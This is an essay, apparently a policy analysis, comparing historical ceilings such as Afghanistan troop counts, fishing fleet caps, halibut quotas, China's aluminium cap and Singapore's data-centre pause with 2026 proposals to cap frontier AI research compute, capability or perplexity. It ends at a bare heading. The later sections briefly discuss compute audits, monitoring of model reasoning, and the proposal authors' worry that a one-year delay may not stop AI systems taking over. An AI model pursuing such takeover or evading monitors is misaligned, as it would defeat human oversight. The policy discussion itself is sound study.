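The Pentagon reported its troop numbers using the "force management level", which left out troops on temporary assignments. According to The Daily World's *US has more troops in Afghanistan than previously disclosed, Pentagon reveals*, a deployment of less than six months counted as temporary. If two soldiers filled the same post one after the other for five months each, neither would appear in the total, even though the post was filled for ten months.

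In NPR's *11,000 U.S. Troops Are In Afghanistan, Thousands More Than Previously Acknowledged* (2017), a defence official said that leaving temporary troops out of the count gave the military more flexibility to meet short-term needs. That is a reasonable argument for engineers who come only to repair a runway. But commanders also used the rule to keep the public count low by moving troops in and out of the country and labelling many of them temporary, according to PBS's *Pentagon admits U.S. has more troops in Afghanistan than previously reported* (2017). A cap on AI researchers would therefore need a rule for visiting staff and consultants, and perhaps for AI agents.

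In August 2017 the defence secretary, Jim Mattis, changed how the Pentagon counted troops. The new total of about 11,000 was 31 per cent above the old one, although no more soldiers had arrived. It included people on temporary duty, troops in combat support agencies and some forces supporting counter-terrorism operations, as Army Times' *Pentagon* reports. It still left out units that had come to replace departing ones. Defense One (2017) put the best estimate perhaps a thousand higher.

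The ceiling still had some effect. Donald Trump had just decided to send more troops when the Pentagon released the new count. The Pentagon expected to have about 15,000 in Afghanistan within months, 4,000 more than were there under the old limit. Trump had changed the strategy as well as the limit, so the ceiling may account for only part of the difference.

### The mechanics who stayed at home

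Commanders saved places under the ceiling by sending incomplete units and hiring contractors to do the missing soldiers' jobs. Lieutenant General Kevin Mangum told a House committee in 2016 that the 101st Combat Aviation Brigade, a helicopter unit, had taken just over 800 of its more than 2,800 soldiers to Afghanistan in 2015. Federal News Network reports that many of the 2,000 who stayed behind were maintenance crews. The few mechanics who went only helped to launch and recover aircraft, and contractors did all the maintenance. The 2,000 soldiers left behind would have taken up about a fifth of the 9,800 places.

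Another helicopter unit, the 1st Combat Aviation Brigade from Fort Riley in Kansas, deployed to Afghanistan in 2016 and also left its mechanics at home. General John Nicholson, who commanded the American and NATO forces there, told senators that he had hired contractors to replace them at greater expense to taxpayers, according to *Army Aviation Brigade Deploys Afghanistan Minus Mechanics* (2017). The Army also had to keep paying the mechanics at Fort Riley, who no longer had the brigade's helicopters to work on.

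The soldiers also lost practice. Their aircraft were in Afghanistan, and Mangum acknowledged that the mechanics were "not doing a whole lot of aviation maintenance" at home. *Deploying Incomplete Units to Afghanistan Hurts Readiness* (2016) reports that he told the committee the Army was building up "a deficit of experience and expertise". An Army document quoted in SOFREP's *Obama's Afghanistan Plan Forcing Army Replace Soldiers Contractors* also warned that skills were eroding. The amount of maintenance did not necessarily fall, but contractors gained the experience that the Army's own mechanics were missing, and the Army became more dependent on them.

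Unlike the Versailles treaty, which also limited the German army's civilian staff, the ceiling in Afghanistan counted only soldiers.

The research ceiling was harder to evade than the troop ceiling for several reasons. Congress writes the number of staff-years into the annual defence spending law, and a sponsor must approve each project before it goes on contract. Under 10 U.S.C. § 4126, the defence secretary must also tell Congress each year how much money and how many staff-years each centre used. In Afghanistan, by contrast, the Pentagon could decide for itself which soldiers were temporary. The work also differed, because a contractor who already knows how to repair an Apache helicopter can quickly replace an Army mechanic, whereas some research centres have spent decades learning about their sponsors' programmes.

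### The civil service in the 1990s

Congress also capped the federal civil service as a whole. The Federal Workforce Restructuring Act of 1994 set a ceiling that fell each year, aiming to cut 272,900 full-time-equivalent posts by fiscal year 1999. The civil service did shrink, but agencies could offer employees up to $25,000 to leave, so the skills the government lost depended partly on who volunteered.

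Paul Light, an American political scientist, argued in *The True Size of Government* (1999) that headcount limits encourage agencies to buy labour they are not allowed to employ. The official headcount then understates the government's size. No reliable count of contractors' employees existed, so Light used an economic model to estimate how many jobs federal contracts supported.

Light's later estimates put the number of federal contract jobs at roughly 5.1 million in 1990, 4.4 million in 1999 and 5.2 million in 2002. On these figures, contractors did not simply take over the posts that the ceilings removed, because contract work was shrinking too. But defence purchases fell after the Cold War, which could hide a move towards contractors in other departments. The growth after 1999 fits Light's argument better, though new security spending after the attacks of September 2001 probably explains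 some of it. The estimates cannot show whether contractors were cheaper than civil servants, because Light calculated the number of jobs from the money spent.

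## Fishing fleets, Chinese aluminium and Singapore's data centres

Governments funded Germany's army, Iran's centrifuges and the American research centres. Governments also cap private industries, where each company can gain by producing more than its rivals. Frontier AI companies would be in much the same position under a cap. The best measurements of how fast a capped unit can improve come from fishing. China has held its total aluminium smelting capacity roughly constant since 2017, and Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022.

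### Boats, tonnage and engine power

Fish in the sea usually belong to nobody until someone catches them, so a crew that leaves fish in the water may be leaving them for a competitor. Governments try to prevent overfishing by capping inputs, such as boats, engine power and days at sea, or the output, which is the catch.

The European Union caps two inputs to fishing. According to the European Commission's *Fishing fleet capacities*, each member country has a ceiling on its fleet's gross tonnage, which measures vessel size, and another on its engine power in kilowatts. A new vessel may enter the fleet only after the same tonnage and power have left it.

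The capped quantities, tonnage and engine power, have fallen steadily since 2000 in the 22 coastal EU member states, according to Agence Europe's *Several segments of EU fishing fleet continue to suffer*. But EurOcean's *EC publishes an evaluation on the ‘Entry/Exit scheme’ for fisheries vessels* summarises an official evaluation that found 190 of 255 groups of vessels still had too much capacity for the fish available to them. Poor fish stocks explain part of that mismatch. The choice of unit probably explains some of the rest, because tonnage and kilowatts do not capture technical progress, as the Commission has acknowledged in a report that Parltrack summarises.

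The evaluation found that national authorities generally do not produce reliable engine-power figures when they register boats. It also recorded complaints that the ceilings made it hard to improve safety and working conditions. A larger cabin, for example, counts towards the tonnage limit even if it doesn't help anyone catch fish.

### How much more one boat can catch

Fisheries scientists use a simple equation to relate catch to effort, which Hoyle (2024), in *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE*, sets out:

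catch = q × effort × density of fish

Effort is whatever the scientist or regulator counts, such as boats or days at sea. Catchability, q, is the share of the stock that one unit of effort removes. A cap on effort does not stop q from rising, and scientists call that rise effort creep or technological creep.

The amount of creep depends on the unit being limited. Under a limit on days at sea, a crew that learns to set its gear more often each day catches more without using extra days. A limit on the number of sets would prevent this. Scientists usually measure the fishing effort of longline boats, which trail a line carrying 3,000 to 4,000 baited hooks, by the number of hooks they set. Adding hooks then counts as extra effort, but using better bait or less visible lines does not.

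Many of the improvements are small, and some keep growing long after the equipment is bought. In Australia's northern prawn fishery, a satellite navigation receiver raised a trawler's fishing power by 4 per cent. Adding a plotter, which shows the boat's position on a chart, brought the gain to 7 per cent in the first year and 12 per cent by the third. The equipment had not changed between those years, so a regulator who counted plotters would have missed the later gain. Hoyle cites an estimate that better radio communication had a much larger effect, doubling the fishing power of Japanese purse seiners (boats that surround a school of fish with a net) during the 1950s.

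Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly (2019) reviewed 51 estimates of growth in fishing power from earlier studies to find a general rate. Most of the estimates were between 2 and 4 per cent a year. The University of British Columbia, where both work, gives the average as 2 per cent. At that rate, a fleet with the same number of boats doubles its fishing power in 35 years.

Palomares and Pauly also noticed that longer studies gave lower rates, and fitted a curve to the pattern:

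growth in per cent a year = 13.8 × (years studied)^−0.511

The curve gives a rate of 4.3 per cent for a ten-year study, 2.6 per cent for 26 years and 1.3 per cent for a century. They suggest that scientists usually publish such estimates to correct for an effective new device over a short period, which would inflate the rates from short studies. Hoyle replies that long studies probably underestimate the rate, because they tend to miss equipment added to existing boats and the knowledge crews accumulate. The true long-run rate is therefore likely to be above 1.3 per cent.

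Other researchers use different figures. Rousseau, Watson and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of global marine fishing fleets and the response of fished resources*, assumed 2.6 per cent a year worldwide. *Technological development in fisheries management*, a review of gear, engines and electronics, puts the average at 3.2 per cent. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* finds a large difference between industrial and artisanal (small-scale) fleets.

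| Estimate | Growth in fishing power per year | Years to double | Boats needed after 20 years to match 100 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial fleets, *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* | 1.4% | 50 | 76 |
| Average of earlier studies, Palomares and Pauly | 2% | 35 | 67 |
| World fleet, assumed by Rousseau and colleagues | 2.6% | 27 | 60 |
| Average in *Technological development in fisheries management* | 3.2% | 22 | 53 |
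| Artisanal fleets, *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* | 5% | 14 | 38 |

These rates do not show that limits on boats made owners buy sonar, because an owner who wants more profit would buy it with or without a cap. But a cap rules out a bigger boat or a stronger engine, so an owner who still wants to catch more than other owners has to spend the money on something else.

Even the slow rates matter over several decades. Rousseau and colleagues estimate that the engine power of the world's fishing fleet grew nearly sixfold between 1950 and 2015, from 25 to 145 gigawatts. At their assumed 2.6 per cent a year, each unit of fishing effort also became about five times as effective, so the fleet's power to catch fish would have grown by that much even if governments had held engine power at its 1950 level. At 2 per cent a year, the EU fleet would have had to shrink by nearly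 40 per cent between 2000 and 2025 to keep its fishing power constant.

### Tightening a limit on inputs

A regulator who caps inputs can allow for technology creep by lowering the cap. Scherrer and Galbraith (2020) build this into a computer model of the world's fisheries in *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections*. The regulator chooses the share of the stock that boats may kill each year and divides it by q, the share killed by one unit of effort, to get the permitted effort. In the runs where q rises by 5 per cent a year, permitted effort has to halve about every 14 years.

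The model also shows why a limit gets harder to enforce as it tightens. Regulation moves fishing effort towards the target, but the profit from extra fishing moves it away. The profit from one unit of effort is the price of fish times q times the fish stock, minus the cost of fishing. Better technology raises q, which forces the regulator to lower the limit and, for a given stock, also makes exceeding it more profitable.

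In the simulations, regulation had to become steadily more effective to prevent overfishing. Where it was weak, better technology stabilised catches and raised profits for a while even as fish stocks kept falling, so a regulator watching only the catch would have thought the policy was working.

An AI regulator would have to tighten a compute cap far faster than a limit on fishing boats. Better algorithms are estimated to make pre-training three times as efficient each year, a gain that would take fishing boats about 55 years at 2 per cent a year.

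A government can also restrict the technology itself. Hoyle cites a study which found that the law prevented almost all innovation in the Dutch herring fisheries for more than 300 years between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. Barnett's proposal to restrict some AI research has a similar purpose, but it would probably be harder to enforce than rules on nets and hulls, which inspectors can look at, because a new training method may be only a few lines of code.

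### Halibut in Alaska

The Alaskan halibut fishery had a limit on its total catch well before 1995. Managers enforced it by closing the season once the fleet had caught enough. The season shrank from about 125 days in 1975 to about 25 in 1980, and by the late 1980s thousands of boats were racing each other in openings of two or three days.

According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program*, the fleet in its last years under this system landed its whole limit, about 43 million pounds, in a few days, even though managers had cut the number of fishing days by about 98 per cent from its 1975 level. Each crew's income depended on how much it could catch before the others used up the total, so owners had good reason to spend money on catching fish faster. The sablefish season in one part of Alaska also shrank,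 from 200 days in 1984 to ten in 1994.

In 1995 managers divided the total catch into individual quotas. Each holder had a share that no competitor could take, and could sell that share. *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program*, Knapp's survey of fishermen's comments, reports that the season went from two or three 24-hour openings to one running from March to November. Crews became smaller, and more of the halibut reached buyers fresh.

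The fleet also shrank, although the quotas limited the catch and not the number of boats. *Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish* reports that the number of halibut vessels fell from 2,057 to 1,090, and that fishermen landed 99 per cent of the 2010 limit. About half the boats that had fished for a few days a year under the old system turned out to be unnecessary.

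Alaska's managers capped the total catch both before and after the 1995 change, which is often, and mostly rightly, described as a move from capping inputs to capping output. Before 1995 they enforced the total by limiting an input, the number of fishing days, and left the boats to compete for the fish. Afterwards each quota holder had a separate output cap. A government that set a national total for AI compute without dividing it among companies could start the same kind of race, with each company buying chips before its rivals used up the allowance.

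An individual limit on output also deals with technological creep. Better sonar helps a quota holder catch the same fish more cheaply, but it does not raise the quota. Regulators can enforce the quota because port inspectors can weigh halibut. The output of AI research is a more capable model, which a regulator can test only after someone has trained it. Even a cap on the FLOP used in training limits an input.

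One drawback of tradable quotas was that ownership became more concentrated. The number of people holding halibut quota fell from 4,829 to 2,772, a loss of more than two-fifths. The rules were meant to slow this concentration. Knapp reports that they restricted the merging of small holdings and allowed only original recipients, or crew members with more than 150 days' experience in an American fishery, to buy quota. The designers of any cap-and-trade scheme for compute would also have to decide how much the largest companies may buy.

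### China's 45 million tonnes of aluminium

China tried to restrain aluminium production long before it set the present ceiling. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its first document against overcapacity in 2003. Enforcement was limited, and output grew by nearly 20 per cent a year, from 4.4 million tonnes in 2002 to 17.8 million in 2010, according to AlCircle's *The past and present of China's aluminium capacity ceiling*.

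By 2017 so many companies were building smelters that they were straining the power system. Beijing then capped smelting capacity at 45 million tonnes a year. Reuters (2026) reports that by the end of 2017 the authorities had halted 5.37 million tonnes of "illegal" capacity and 6.19 million tonnes that did not comply with the rules. Together these were about a quarter of the new cap.

Since then a company that wants to build a smelter has had to close an old one of the same capacity. The rule resembles the EU's for fishing boats. Argus Media reports that one producer, Wanjiang, plans to demolish an old smelter in Henan province in December 2027 to complete such a swap. Another, Yidian, planned to replace capacity in Henan with a smelter in Inner Mongolia, so production can move between provinces while the national total stays the same. Under this system an outdated smelter is worth more than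 its machinery, because closing it gives the right to build a new one.

The swaps modernised the industry by replacing less efficient plants with new ones, and Reuters describes the enforcement as rigorous. Aluminium makers fared much better than armour makers did under the battleship holiday, which let navies keep old ships but left the armour makers with almost nothing to build.

Output continued to rise for some years as companies used more of their existing capacity. In February 2025 capacity stood at 45.81 million tonnes, of which 43.64 million was in use, according to SMM's *What happens when China’s aluminium production peaks*. AlCircle's *Aluminium nears 46Mt, exceeds 45Mt cap* puts output at 22.34 million tonnes in the first half of 2026, up from 21.85 million a year earlier and 21.3 million the year before that. At the 2026 pace, full-year output would be just over 45 million tonnes.

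Operators can also get slightly more from a smelter than its official capacity. The consultancy AZ Global, cited by Reuters, put China's effective capacity at 45.26 million tonnes and estimated that smelters ran at 99.7 per cent of it in August 2026. After nine years, effective capacity was 0.6 per cent above the ceiling. A fishing fleet improving by 2 per cent a year would have gained about 20 per cent in that time. Much of the difference arises because China counts smelters by the tonnes of metal they can make, and a more modern smelter with the same rating makes about the same amount.

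Output alone is a weak test of how strict a cap is, because output can fall when demand does, whatever the government allows. *China's aluminum output hits record while steel sinks* reports that aluminium output reached a record under its cap while steel output was falling. China's two attempts to cap aluminium make a clearer comparison, because demand was growing in both periods but only the second cap was backed by closures and a swap rule.

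### Growth outside the aluminium cap

The ceiling covers primary aluminium, which smelters make from alumina, a refined ore. It does not cover alumina or recycled metal. Companies have built so much alumina capacity that the price of alumina has collapsed, which lowers smelters' costs. In March 2025 the industry ministry reaffirmed the cap and set a target of 15 million tonnes of recycled aluminium, according to SMM's *China Unveils 2025–2027 Aluminium Industry Action Plan* (2025). That would equal a third of the capped capacity. Recycling needs far less electricity than smelting, so Beijing has good reason to encourage the switch to recycled metal.

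Companies that want to make more primary metal have gone abroad, mainly to Indonesia. The Tsingshan Group and its partner Huafon opened the Hua Chin smelter there in 2025, with a capacity of 480,000 tonnes a year. They could build quickly because Chinese companies had already built power and transport infrastructure in industrial parks for nickel. S&P Global reports that Shandong Nanshan Aluminum approved $437 million to double its Indonesian capacity. An Indonesian company with a Chinese partner started up the first 500,000 tonnes of a planned 1.5 million tonnes of capacity in December 2025.

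Chinese companies are also planning smelters in Kazakhstan, where Xinfa intends to build 2.4 million tonnes of capacity. In Angola, a Chinese consortium built a first phase of 120,000 tonnes with equipment from China, probably from a smelter that had closed under the swap rule. If so, closing the old smelter gave a company the right to build a new one in China, and the old equipment was then reused in Angola.

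Hua Chin, the full Indonesian project with the Chinese partner, the Kazakh plan and the first phase in Angola total 4.5 million tonnes, a tenth of the domestic ceiling. Much of this has not been built yet, and the total leaves out several projects. Some of it might have gone ahead without a cap, because Indonesia offered sites with power and transport in place. But S&P Global's report links the investment to the cap, and the timing fits, since Hua Chin opened when China's smelters had little spare capacity left.

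Whether this displacement counts as a failure depends on what the cap was for. A smelter in Indonesia puts no strain on the Chinese grid, so the ceiling still does what Beijing wanted in 2017, but it would be a poor way to limit the world's aluminium output. A national cap would be a poor way to slow frontier AI for the same reason, since a model trained abroad can be just as capable as one trained at home.

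Reuters attributes the strong margins of Chinese aluminium producers partly to the cap, which keeps new domestic competitors from adding supply, and partly to cheap alumina. An industry that earns more under a limit has a reason to defend it, which Sheffield's armour makers never had.

### Singapore's pause on data centres

Singapore's limit was the closest to a cap on an AI programme's computing facilities. In 2019 the government began a review of the data centre industry and stopped construction of new centres. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *EDB and IMDA launch pilot data centre call for application* explains that data centres use a lot of land, water and energy and add to the country's carbon emissions. The city's data centres had a total capacity of about 1,000 megawatts in 2021, according to Rajah & Tann's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022).

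The pause applied to new approvals. Data Center Dynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk, and GDS for 80MW data center trial* notes that companies could still build facilities the government had already authorised. Total capacity could therefore keep rising for a while, as the number of Soviet missile launchers did after 1972 while the last authorised silos and submarines were finished. Existing centres stayed open, and their owners could replace old servers with newer ones that do more computing for the same electricity. Computing power could therefore have grown even if the total number of megawatts had stayed fixed.

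In July 2022 the government replaced the pause with a competition for a small amount of new capacity. A year later it chose four winners to share about 80 megawatts, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Four data centre proposals selected* (2023). This was 8 per cent of the capacity in 2021. Mingtiandi's *Singapore picks AirTrunk, Equinix, GDS and Microsoft in data centre pilot programme* reports more than 20 bids and says the agencies hoped to allocate more capacity within 12 to 18 months. The winners included Microsoft and a partnership between AirTrunk and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

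By replacing the freeze with rationing, the government could choose which companies grew and how efficient their buildings had to be. It received over 20 bids for four places, so most bidders had to wait or build elsewhere.

Many developers did build elsewhere, and Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait, became a large data-centre market. Its cheaper land and power would have attracted some of them even without Singapore's pause. Johor is also so close that companies in Singapore can use servers there with almost no extra delay. A limit on data-centre construction in one small country is especially easy to get round, because computing work can cross the border by cable and doesn't have to be shipped like aluminium from an Indonesian smelter.

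## Proposed ceilings on the compute AI companies spend on research

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed a limit for the United States under which companies could own as many chips as they liked but use only about 5 per cent of their compute for capabilities R&D. This is roughly the reverse of Singapore's approach, which limited how much data-centre capacity companies could build and let them decide what to run on it. A November version by Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen raises the ceiling to 15 per cent and gives a much more detailed method of checking compliance. Senior figures at Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies the ceiling would bind, have suggested limiting the capability of models instead.

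### Seventy per cent for customers

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project published its response, *How to pace the US frontier*, a week later. It wrote the paper in about a week and called the ideas tentative.

The compute proposal would require each company to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 per cent for capabilities R&D. The first minimum keeps existing models in use and lets companies keep earning money from them. Raising it to 100 per cent would amount to a pause, because companies would have no compute left for training. Even then, engineers could keep making inference cheaper, and a company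 that saw the pause coming could generate training data beforehand.

The 70 per cent threshold would achieve little if customers did research on the company's behalf. The group therefore proposes banning companies from buying AI-generated data from outsiders or training on what their customers send. Auditors with employee-level access would check that the customers were real.

Auditors would find the 25 per cent harder to check, because a company knows far more about its research than they do and much of the work improves both safety and capability. The group therefore proposes making companies publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

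Publication could make the safety work less useful, because researchers may keep their company's best methods out of experiments that competitors will read. The group would exempt some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. It would also start the minimum at 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capabilities, and raise it once the rules worked.

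The proposed minimum of a quarter of all compute is far more than at least one company now uses for safety. Anthropic measured its own use for a week in July 2026 and found that safety work took 6 per cent of its R&D compute, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). R&D is only part of the total, so Anthropic would have to increase safety's share at least fourfold to meet the minimum. Anthropic added that safety research usually needs less compute than training large models does. It is therefore unclear whether a company could use a quarter of its compute well on safety. The proposal would let companies donate compute to outside safety organisations.

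### What the August model assumes

The group used its own forecasting model to estimate the effect of these minimums, assuming that they apply once AI systems can do all of a company's software engineering, a milestone the group calls Automated Coder. Team members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They agreed that strict pacing should start by then, but not on whether it should start immediately.

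The model also assumes that a fifth of the safety compute ends up helping capabilities, which is equivalent to another 5 per cent of compute. The modelled companies therefore have the equivalent of 10 per cent for capabilities R&D, twice the nominal ceiling. The one-fifth share is a guess, and if it were half instead, the equivalent would be 17.5 per cent.

The group doubts that a constant share is the best rule. In its model, most of the extra time comes while AI systems are relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when a mistake would be more dangerous and more capable systems could help with safety research. A government could tighten the share as capability rises, and the group recommends adjusting the minimums this way. Someone would then have to measure capability as well as compute.

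### Logging, disclosure and audit

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) starts with measuring compute. Its method, Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, has four steps, and companies could begin the first three without a law.

A company first logs every job on its chips. Each entry records the chip type, the hours used, who ran the job and, for research, the code and data. If an AI agent started the job, the log identifies the agent. For customer jobs, the company also keeps the transcript unless it has promised not to.

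The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as Nvidia H100-equivalent hours, and sorts the jobs using both AI and human reviewers. Any work that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. This is stricter than the August approach, which tried to avoid having to separate capabilities work from safety work. The stricter rule prevents companies from exempting capabilities work because it also improves safety, but a safety team whose experiments happen to make a model more capable would have to compete with the training teams for the same 15 per cent. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities work precisely.

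In the third step, the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an account of its methods and likely errors. It would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute were in the wrong class, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project about 96 per cent of the time. If only a fiftieth were, the chance would be about 45 per cent. A reader would still have to recognise the misclassified project from the company's own description.

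In the last step, an independent auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements are punished. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that companies file under SB 53, a California transparency law, and moving later to financial reports. The AI commentator thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives a reason to move quickly by accusing Anthropic of writing one document for SB 53 and keeping another as its real policy.

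### How far an audit could be wrong

Dean and Larsen say that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real ceiling would give companies a strong incentive to evade it. They worry most that a company might misclassify capabilities work or use outside compute that it never logs. Both can happen without anyone deciding to lie, since staff under pressure to stay below the ceiling will tend to settle doubtful cases in their own favour. Dean and Larsen also consider the possibility that executives deceive the auditor and that employees deceive the executives.

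They argue that, with additional measures, an audit could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company that reported using 15 per cent for research could really be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than a 15 per cent ceiling allows. A stricter ceiling needs a more accurate audit, because the same error would let a company use more than double the research compute allowed under a 5 per cent ceiling.

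The 6 per cent is the designers' own estimate for a system that does not yet exist, and it depends on auditors having extensive access. Early experience with outside access is mixed. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, see unreleased benchmark scores and interview its researchers. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic redacted much of the report, partly because the details might help others speed up. thezvi complains that the evaluators companies have since let in do not get the full access of an employee, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

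Auditing compute would also be harder than inspecting Natanz, where an inspector could see which model of centrifuge was spinning. One rack of chips may be serving customers while an identical rack trains a new model, and an auditor could tell them apart only from the logs.

### From 64 per cent to 19

Dean and Larsen illustrate their plan with an imaginary company before and after it shifts its compute:

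| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Some of the customer work also feeds back into training. When that part is counted, the share that goes to capabilities falls from 66 per cent to 20. The ceiling applies to the figure that includes this work, so a company cannot escape it by training on its customers' conversations.

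On the day of the change, compute for capabilities R&D falls by a factor of 64 ÷ 19, or about 3.4. Compute for customers rises 2.7-fold. But the company can go on buying chips. If total compute grows by a factor r each year, the time until research compute is back at its old level is:

years to recover = ln(64 ÷ 19) ÷ ln(r)

With r at 2.5, compute for capabilities research would return to its earlier level in 1.3 years, or about 16 months. A company with 100,000 chips would cut the number it uses for this research from 64,000 to 19,000. Sixteen months later, it would have about 340,000 chips and could again use 64,000 for the research.

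The 2.5 is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. The next table gives the recovery time for several growth rates. The highest is fivefold a year, which is the growth rate of training compute for the largest models. Total compute may grow at a different rate. The column for 10 per cent represents the August proposal with its assumed spillover.

| Growth in total compute per year | Ceiling of 19% | Ceiling of 15% | Ceiling of 10% | Ceiling of 5% |
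|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 21 months | 25 months | 32 months | 44 months |
| 2.5× | 16 months | 19 months | 24 months | 33 months |
| 3× | 13 months | 16 months | 20 months | 28 months |
| 5× | 9 months | 11 months | 14 months | 19 months |

A share ceiling therefore cuts research compute suddenly and then lets it grow as fast as the whole fleet. To hold research compute at 19,000 chips, the government would have to lower the ceiling to 7.6 per cent after one year and about 3 per cent after two. It could instead set a fixed limit in chip-hours, which would not rise when the company bought more chips.

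Better algorithms shorten the recovery further. If they kept making each operation three times as productive every year, the company's effective research compute would return to its old level in about seven months. The ceiling might slow that improvement, so seven months is probably an underestimate.

Growth under the ceiling would also depend on customers. With a 15 per cent ceiling, a company that wants one more chip for research has to add nearly six more for other uses. If customers will pay for the use of those six, the ceiling costs the company little. If they won't, each research chip becomes several times as expensive, and the company may stop expanding. A company with twice as many chips as its rival would also be allowed to do twice as much research, which gives both a reason to keep buying chips.

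Under a freeze on hardware, a company can still move chips from serving customers to research as inference needs less compute. A ceiling on the share of compute used for research prevents this.

### A delay of about a year

Larsen and Dean (2026), who present the plan on the AI Futures Project's blog, roughly estimate that a 15 per cent ceiling from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress driven by recursive self-improvement.

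Simple arithmetic gives a delay of the same order. Suppose the explosion required as much research compute as the imaginary company would otherwise have used in 2027, and the company's fleet grew 2.5-fold a year. Under a 15 per cent ceiling, the company would need about 26 months to do that much computing, a delay of 14 months. This estimate ignores other influences on progress, such as the work of human researchers, and nobody knows how much compute such an explosion would take. It also assumes that the company obeys the ceiling exactly. If the company used 21 per cent, which an audit might miss, the delay would shrink to about ten months.

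Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and they want governments to use the time to set up a more durable arrangement, such as an international agreement. They also write that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail. Their better-supported claim is that almost any slowdown needs verified disclosures, because a company could otherwise follow a rule only for the compute it reports.

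### The case for limiting capability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants to slow frontier AI development, but by a different method. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for American legislation. They include a possible wait before a new model may help build its successor, and safety thresholds, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes as conditions a company would have to meet before advancing its models further. The length of the slowdown would then depend on how long companies took to meet the safety conditions, and a company that met them at once would not have to slow down.

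Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that powerful AI would bring great benefits, that companies can build it safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Most of his argument is against stopping, and a ceiling on the share of compute spent on research would still let companies train models. But his point about authoritarian states applies to any limit that binds only American companies.

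In June 2026, Anthropic proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and have large AI revenues or research budgets. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it wanted to eventually replace the compute threshold with capability criteria, because the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall.

Anthropic's models support this objection. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that these included models that advanced the frontier. A limit of 10^26 FLOP on single training runs would not have prevented them. The objection is weaker against a share ceiling, which covers experiments, data generation and failed runs as well as the final training run. But a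 company that learned to do more with its 15 per cent could still advance quickly.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit on a measure called perplexity. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimates how likely each possible next token is. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text that it has not seen before. If p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then over n tokens:

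loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both measures. Researchers often quote the loss itself, which is also called log-perplexity or pre-training loss.

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) gives his example of a milestone, a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not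 say what the first limit should be or when it should start. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea.

A limit on loss is attractive because it would account for better algorithms and better data as well as more chips. If a company finds a way to reach the same loss with a third of the compute, a compute ceiling lets it use the savings to reach a lower loss, while a loss limit stops it at the same point. A loss limit resembles an individual quota in the halibut fishery, since both restrict results rather than inputs. A developer can also measure loss during training, so it could stop a run before it crossed the limit.

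Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems once the company upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He expected further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi accepts this account but points out that everything else about the models was improving too, so the lower log-perplexity may not have caused the jump.

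Comparing companies is also difficult. Developers divide text into tokens differently, and a model that uses longer tokens has more to predict at each step. Microsoft could report a comparable figure of 0.819 for one of its models only because it used OpenAI's way of dividing text and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced Microsoft's result, suggested measuring the loss per byte of text instead, which would correct for differences in token length. Companies would still need a common test set that none of them had trained on.

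### Kaplan's reply

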